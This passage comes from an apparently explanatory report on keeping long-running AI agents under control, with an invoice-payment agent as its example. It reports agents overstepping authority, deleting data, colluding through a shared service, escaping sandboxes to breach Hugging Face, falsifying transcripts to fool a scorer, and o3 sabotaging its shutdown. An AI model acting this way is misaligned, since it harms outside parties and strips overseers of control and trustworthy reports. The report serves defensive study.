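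Something similar could happen when the invoice agent's supplier replaces the model on day 40. The new model may do well in tests that start with an empty history, but in the company's system it inherits the old model's notes and past decisions. If the old model had stopped checking purchase orders, the new one might not check them either. The company should test the replacement on a copy of the agent's real history. The effect varied a lot in Menon and colleagues' second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, so their results don't predict how an accounts department's agent would behave.

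Agents can exceed their authority within a single task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. The more capable models took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting unnecessary data early in the task. The tasks were a stress test, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. A human review of 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so some violations may have been hard to avoid.

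A precise statement of purpose seems to help. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) put an agent under pressure to contact more people than its instructions allowed. The agent contacted people it shouldn't have in 13 of 15 runs when its purpose was vague, and in 4 of 15 when its purpose was specific. But in all 30 runs, it made at least one database query that dropped a required restriction. Checking only the messages it sent would have missed this problem in 11 of the 15 runs with a specific purpose.

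### Why attestation still succeeds on day 60

On day 60, the invoice agent could pass every check the bank makes. The processor correctly reports the approved enforcement point, the policy has the digest the manager signed, the tool list matches the certificate, and the certificate is less than an hour old. But the false note from day 12 is in a database that none of these digests cover, and the agent takes the account number for the next payment from that note.

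Otsuka and colleagues argue that checking an agent at a single point in time is inherently incomplete, because its configuration can change between enrolment and action. They say a certificate for a running program authenticates "the container and not the content".

A digest of the memory would be more useful in each receipt than in the signed configuration. The memory may change after every invoice, so a digest in the configuration would almost never match. With a digest in each receipt, and if the company kept copies of the memory, an auditor could establish exactly which notes the agent had when it paid invoice 417.

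The same gap affects test reports. A report from day 1 describes how the agent behaved with an empty memory, so it may not describe how the agent behaves now, even if its model, prompt and tools haven't changed.

### Comparing the remedies

Companies could reload the rules after each summary, sign memory entries, reset the memory, repeat the attestation or ask for fresh approval. Each of these deals with different changes:

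| Remedy | False note from day 12 | Rule missing from a summary | New model on day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload the rules after each summary | No effect | Restores the rule | No effect |
| Sign memory entries with their source | Shows that the note came from an invoice | No effect | No effect |
| Reset the memory every night | Deletes the note that night | Restores the rule if the reset reloads it | No effect |
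| Repeat the attestation | Misses the note | Misses the loss | Reveals the change if the supplier attests its model |
| Require fresh approval every month | Finds the note if the reviewer reads the memory | Finds the loss if the reviewer reads the summary | Leads to new tests if the supplier reports the change |

Only the first has convincing test results. Chen stored the rules separately and reinserted them word for word after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens each time. Violations fell to zero in all seven models. In a separate test on three models, agents with reloaded rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, so they weren't just refusing everything.

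The protection weakened when a message in the conversation falsely claimed to be a policy update from the operator. Violations then rose to 17%, or to 10% if the reloaded rule stated that no message could override it. Chen concludes that genuine updates must arrive outside the text the model reads. A signed policy at an enforcement point meets this requirement, because a message can't change the policy without the manager's key.

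Signed memory would work on a similar principle. A separate memory service, whose key the agent can't use, would sign each entry together with its source:

```
Entry:      Harbour Paper uses the account ending 2291
Source:     invoice 417, received by e-mail
Written:    day 12, by the invoice agent
Expires:    day 19
Signature:  the memory service's
```

The signature lets a rule exclude account numbers that came from invoices, though it doesn't make the note true. Notes also have to keep their source when they are rewritten. If the agent condenses ten notes into one, the new note should carry the least trusted source of the ten. Otherwise "from an invoice" turns into "written by the invoice agent", and the note looks more reliable than it is.

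A nightly reset limits how long a false note can last. A note saved on day 12 could affect at most the rest of that day's 20 invoices, instead of up to 1,560 more after that day. The reset doesn't make any single invoice safer, so the 83% from the opening calculation stays the same. It also deletes useful notes, such as which suppliers send duplicate invoices. The company could keep those in a reviewed file that the agent can read but not change. Anthropic recommends a related measure, isolating each session's memory so that it can't contaminate another's.

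Repeated attestation mainly shortens the time before somebody notices a changed program, policy or tool list. Fresh approval can cover everything in the table, but only if the reviewer gets enough information to make a decision. If a monthly request contained only an "approve" button, the manager would probably click it out of habit. The request could include the notes added since the last review, the current model version, any changed tools and the results of tests run with the current memory. For a 90-day job, reviews on days 30 and 60 would be enough, with an extra one whenever the model or the policy changed.

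There seem to be no published tests of signed memory, scheduled resets, repeated attestation or periodic re-approval on an agent that has run for weeks, so for now the case for these four remedies rests mostly on reasoning about how they would work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) noted that earlier work had neither proposed defences against false memories from untrusted tools nor measured how much such defences would reduce an agent's usefulness, and it set out to do both.

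### Authority that outlives its purpose

An agent can also keep its authority after the job that required it has ended. Suppose the invoice job ends on day 90 but nobody switches the agent off. Its software keeps requesting a new certificate every hour and a new token every few minutes, and the servers keep issuing them, so the agent's authority never ends even though each credential is short-lived. To prevent this, the company has to store the end date on the servers that issue the credentials, so that those servers refuse every renewal after day 90. Mallah says that many agent frameworks give agents broad credentials that last indefinitely, and recommends that permissions expire unless a person renews them.

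The company can't rely on the agent to stop by itself. In tests by Cao and colleagues, one limit was that the agent shouldn't continue or make new plans after its task was over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed this limit in about 20% of the tasks and Qwen3.6-35B in about 22%.

An agent's authority can also remain in force after the person who granted it leaves the company. If the finance manager leaves on day 45, her signature on the policy still verifies, and the agent's tokens still name her as the person it acts for. The signature is still good evidence of what she decided on day 1, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company still wants the agent to pay invoices. Cancelling her authority at once would stop all payments, but ignoring her departure would leave nobody responsible for them. A reasonable compromise would be to give her successor a few days to review and sign the policy, and to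 hold all payments if the successor hasn't signed by then. Any large payment that she approved but the agent hasn't yet sent should go to the successor for a new decision.

Borrowed authority causes similar trouble even when nobody has left. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the required two-person sign-off and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer presumably needed that access for other work, but fixing the bug didn't require all of it.

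A policy can change while the agent is in the middle of a task. Suppose the manager lowers the limit to $3,000 at 10:00 on day 55, and at 10:02 the agent requests a $4,000 payment that it planned under the old limit. The enforcement point should apply the policy in force when the payment is about to run, and hold the payment for approval. A policy change can also make an earlier approval insufficient. If the new policy requires two approvers for large payments, a $9,600 payment that one person approved at 9:58 no longer meets it. Recording the policy version in each approval would let the enforcement point detect this and request approval again.

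The agent may not adjust to the new policy. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An invoice agent that behaved the same way would keep requesting payments under the old limit. The enforcement point would hold each payment, but the agent might then start splitting them into smaller ones.

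Temporary instructions are especially easy to break if they exist only as text. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on all changes, according to Wang and colleagues. If the finance manager wants to suspend payments for a week, she should block them at the enforcement point or withdraw the agent's access to the bank, not just tell the agent.

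Ending an agent's authority also requires people who can take over its work. Mallah warns that staff gradually lose the ability to do a job by hand after they delegate it, so an organisation may keep the formal power to shut an agent down but be unable to use it. If by day 90 nobody in accounts can still process 20 invoices a day, the company will be under pressure to renew the agent's permissions without a proper review.

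## Detecting and stopping harm that builds up over time

Suppose Harbour Paper sends an invoice for $24,500 while the approver is on holiday. The invoice agent splits it into five payments of $4,900, each with its own invoice number. The enforcement point allows all five because the account is on the supplier list and no payment exceeds $5,000. A rule that adds up the payments on each invoice doesn't help, because each invoice number has only one payment.

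### Limits on totals

The company can add a rule that holds any payment that would take a supplier's total for the week above $10,000, until a person approves it. If the agent sends the payments one after another, the first three come out like this:

| Payment | Amount | Week's total if it goes through | $5,000 rule | $10,000 weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,900 | $4,900 | Allow | Allow |
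| 2 | $4,900 | $9,800 | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | $4,900 | $14,700 | Allow | Hold |

The fourth and fifth payments would also take the total to $14,700, so the enforcement point holds them too. By then, $9,800 has left the account. The limit only caps the loss. An agent that stayed just below the limit could send one supplier $9,800 every seven days, or $127,400 over the 90-day job. A further limit for the whole 90 days would reduce that total.

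The company also has to define a week. If the count restarts every Monday, the agent can make two payments on Friday and two on Monday, for a total of $19,600 in four days. Counting payments over the previous seven days avoids this.

The enforcement point can apply the $5,000 rule by checking only the current payment. To apply the weekly limit, it needs a record of earlier payments, including those made by other agents. Suppose the company runs a separate invoice agent for each of its two offices, each with its own enforcement point and running total. Each agent can send Harbour Paper $9,800, so the supplier can receive $19,600 without anyone reviewing it. The two enforcement points need to share one total.

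Even a shared total can fail if both agents request a payment at the same moment. If Harbour Paper has already received $4,900, each enforcement point reads that figure, adds its own $4,900 payment, gets $9,800 and allows the payment. The true total is then $14,700. To prevent this, the program that keeps the total has to handle requests one at a time and add each payment before allowing it. It should subtract the amount only if the bank confirms that the payment failed. If the program stops working, the enforcement points should hold all payments, because otherwise anyone who can crash it can remove the limit.

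The company also has to decide which totals to limit. If it limits payments to each supplier name, two suppliers that share a bank account can together receive twice the limit, and a limit on money doesn't stop data from leaving. For example, one agent may have permission to copy the supplier list to a shared folder, and another may have permission to e-mail files from that folder to suppliers. Together, they can send every supplier's bank details outside the company. The company can forbid this combination once somebody thinks of it, but nobody can list every harmful combination, because an agent with ten tools that makes ten calls per invoice has 10 billion possible sequences of calls.

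Mallah compares an agent that misuses its permissions to a dishonest employee. Such an agent can gradually gather data, credentials and influence without any single step breaking a rule. Mallah recommends treating this accumulation as a warning sign in itself. The invoice company could count the supplier records its agent opens and the credentials it holds, and have a person investigate if either number grows faster than the number of invoices.

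### Harm from interacting agents

Mallah also argues in the comment to NIST that checking agents one by one misses harm that comes from their interaction. A framework that certifies each agent separately can approve a group of agents that all follow their own rules but cause harm together. Mallah's example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents created a religion, hired people outside normal channels and wrote malware, which none of their designers had intended.

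According to Mallah, nobody has a validated method for predicting or detecting such behaviour. The comment therefore recommends simpler limits, including a cap on how many new agents an agent can start without a person's permission, and monitoring of the whole group for unusual communication between agents. Much stronger evidence for Mallah's argument emerged four months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

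### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards that its public products have. All the agents could download software packages from one internal service.

Agents had been using that service to leave one another notes since May, according to OpenAI's August technical report. At first, they mostly asked for files missing from their tasks. They had permission to use the service, and could leave notes without breaking into anything. By July, some had found a way onto the internet, where they collected working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. They used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to break into its systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production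 workers (programs that process users' data) and downloaded four private code repositories.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Published figures for the attack vary widely, mainly because they count different things:

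| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| More than 70,000 | Messages and files that agents posted on the board |
| 1.2 million | Separate entries on the board, because agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces |
| About 17,600 | Attackers' actions that Hugging Face recovered |

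The first four figures come from Wijk and colleagues. The last comes from a timeline Hugging Face published in late July, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It is a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. Hugging Face's earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026) put the number at more than 17,000.

Accounts of the attack's length differ for a similar reason. Hugging Face's timeline covers about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but the agents spent the earlier days preparing on other systems. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes another passage from the timeline, which puts the time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. This fits OpenAI's account, which dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677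 actions, or 44% of the total, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The companies and the outside investigators also disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Their explanation is probably better than Hugging Face's because they read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face couldn't do.

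### What the logs revealed

Hugging Face used AI models to analyse its record of the attack and reconstructed the events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

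Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that these cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Some of the gaps came from sandbox resets, which erased recent activity.

Agents also falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts to deceive the automated scorer, so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and more skilful ones might have escaped detection.

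The investigators couldn't read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They found no sign that the agents had lied, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say readers are told about any removal that was important to their conclusions.

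The findings partly support Mallah's argument. Together, the agents achieved things they probably couldn't have achieved alone, in part because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But many individual actions were plainly outside the agents' limits. OpenAI offers customers a review model that checks risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Checking agents one by one could therefore have caught much of the attack, though probably not the harmless-looking notes that preceded it.

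### What attestation would have changed

OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package service. With a separate credential for each agent, the service could have logged which agent left each note. Responders could then have cut off those agents without stopping the rest.

Signed receipts from the services that received the agents' requests would have helped investigators find falsified transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained administrator access to the package service by then. A hash-chained record with an outside witness would have exposed any later change to the entries it covered.

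However, these measures wouldn't have stopped the attack. Remote attestation would have succeeded, because OpenAI's machines had loaded the models and software that OpenAI chose. The Hugging Face credentials were genuine, so their signatures would have passed a check too. Binding each credential to a private key would have made the exposed ones useless to the agents, but the agents also exploited software flaws. They obtained a signing key from OpenAI's package service and used it to issue themselves administrator credentials, which the service accepted.

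OpenAI also had warning signs before the attack but didn't act on them effectively. After an alert on 27 June, responders found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. OpenAI claims, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the outside investigators didn't check this claim.

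### From action to discovery to notice

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and informed the company, nine days after the break-in began.

Notice took much longer in another case. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The article doesn't give the date of discovery, so it is unclear how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow notification. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, and a legal deadline could shorten the time from discovery to notice. A contract with the agent's operator could also set a deadline, but only for the organisations that signed it.

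Such delays can last longer than the evidence is kept. If the invoice agent accessed another company's system on day 1 and notice took 84 days, that company would learn about it on day 85. TechRadar describes 90-day log retention as typical, which would leave the company about six days to save its logs from day 1. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and after a delay that long the logs from day 1 might already be gone.

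### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. They write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order requires federal agencies to do so in official communications, ExecutiveGov reports.

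The document defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

By this definition, a payment caused by the thief's hidden sentence or the "addendum C" backdoor is not a control incident, because an attacker directed the agent. Splitting the $24,500 invoice probably is one, because it defeats the implicit rule that a person reviews large payments. The National Law Review also reports that the document gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example. But when an alert arrives, the responders don't yet know what caused the payments. The company should therefore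 begin the same response in all three cases and classify the event later.

The practices cover five stages. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice agent:

| Stage | Main recommendations | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, expect agents to find weaknesses, and build a fast way to stop them | Let staff cut off the agent's bank access in one step |
| Detect | Monitor the agent and its surroundings, and test the monitors | Add a decoy supplier record that no genuine invoice needs, and alert staff if the agent opens it |
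| Respond | Preserve evidence, including refused calls, then stop the agent and pause similar ones | Pause the agents at both offices |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies and test the controls before restarting | Replay the five payments of $4,900 against the new weekly limit |
| Report | Notify affected parties and meet legal duties to inform government | Tell the bank and any supplier whose data leaked |

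The document also recommends that people verify important facts and that investigators cross-check them with models from outside the family that caused the incident. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 would meet this standard, but METR and Redwood's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol falls short. The agencies published their advice after both investigations.

TechRadar's article argues that the practices overlook the organisations that agents harm. It reports that four large AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of the named victims was training or testing an agent at the time. However, the document setting out the practices says that companies using such agents may also apply it.

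This criticism is only partly fair. Under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. But the practices include no guidance for victims on how to prepare, what to log or how to respond before anyone contacts them.

TechRadar also criticised the practices for omitting identity logs. This omission matters most to the victim, because the agent's operator may have no access to those logs. The operator also can't cancel another organisation's credentials, and the practices cover revoking only those it controls. In July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, but they had to be cancelled by Hugging Face, which had already replaced two by the time OpenAI contacted it.

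The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Who can stop the agent, and how much to stop

Mallah argues that monitors need the power to shut agents down, because an agent can do a lot of damage before a person responds to an alert. People may also decide not to intervene. OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue.

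OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that hour, the invoice agent could still make 25 calls and process two or three invoices. A weekly limit takes effect immediately, but it only prevents the harm it covers.

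If the invoice company stopped everything at the first alert, a false alarm would halt its payments, and a thief could trigger one on purpose. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may suspend too much if they can't tell how far an incident extends. Saul (2026), who manages incident response at AWS, recommends deciding in advance what can be isolated without disrupting the business. The company could first hold payments to one supplier, then hold all payments, and shut down the agent only if the problem continues.

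### Why a shutdown leaves work to do

If the company ends the agent's process after the bank accepts payment for an invoice but before the agent updates the ledger, a person or a replacement agent may pay the invoice again. The enforcement point should therefore keep its own list of the payments it has sent, which staff can compare with the bank's records.

Copies and sub-agents may also keep running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model and closely related models, but they found and stopped another version on 29 July. In the invoice company, stopping the main agent might leave the reader working through a queue of documents, and a scheduled job could restart the main agent the next morning. To stop them all, the company needs an up-to-date list of every agent, what each one started and which credentials it holds.

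Credentials can remain valid after the process that used them ends. The company can cancel the invoice agent's tokens, but it also has to look for passwords the agent found and new accounts it created. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created in the package service. They also had good reason to search for anything else left behind, because on 19 July agents using a different model had found key material from earlier activity in the service and used it to regain administrator access. The invoice agent's saved notes could also mislead its replacement, as poisoned memory can.

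An agent may resist being stopped. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The result doesn't show how often newer models would do this, but it is a reason to cut off the agent's bank access externally instead of asking it to stop.

Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Mallah points out that nobody can recall settled payments or sent messages, and that other people may have acted on them before the company notices. Mallah recommends preferring reversible actions, holding outgoing actions before they take effect, and requiring a person to approve those that can't be undone.

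The invoice company could hold each day's payments until five o'clock. Staff would then have almost seven hours to cancel a payment that the agent requested at 10:03, and could do so by removing it from the list. They would also see the day's payments together, so they might notice five payments of $4,900 to Harbour Paper. Most suppliers wouldn't object to a delay of a few hours. The company would need a different safeguard for e-mails, because a supplier may be waiting for a reply.

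### Restarting safely

The federal practices recommend that before restarting an agent, the operator rebuild its software from verified copies and fix the flaws that the agent exploited. The operator should also confirm that the monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanism work, and record who accepted the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the operator should avoid a recovery method that reinforces the harmful behaviour or makes it harder to detect next time.

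Replaying the incident shows whether the new controls would have caught it. For the invoice company, this means sending the five payments of $4,900 to a test copy of the enforcement point and checking that it holds the third. But a replay doesn't test for other ways the agent could cause harm. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, it blocked the route that agents had used to take control. Agents then found a different, previously unknown flaw, which a replay of the earlier incident wouldn't have exposed, and were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.
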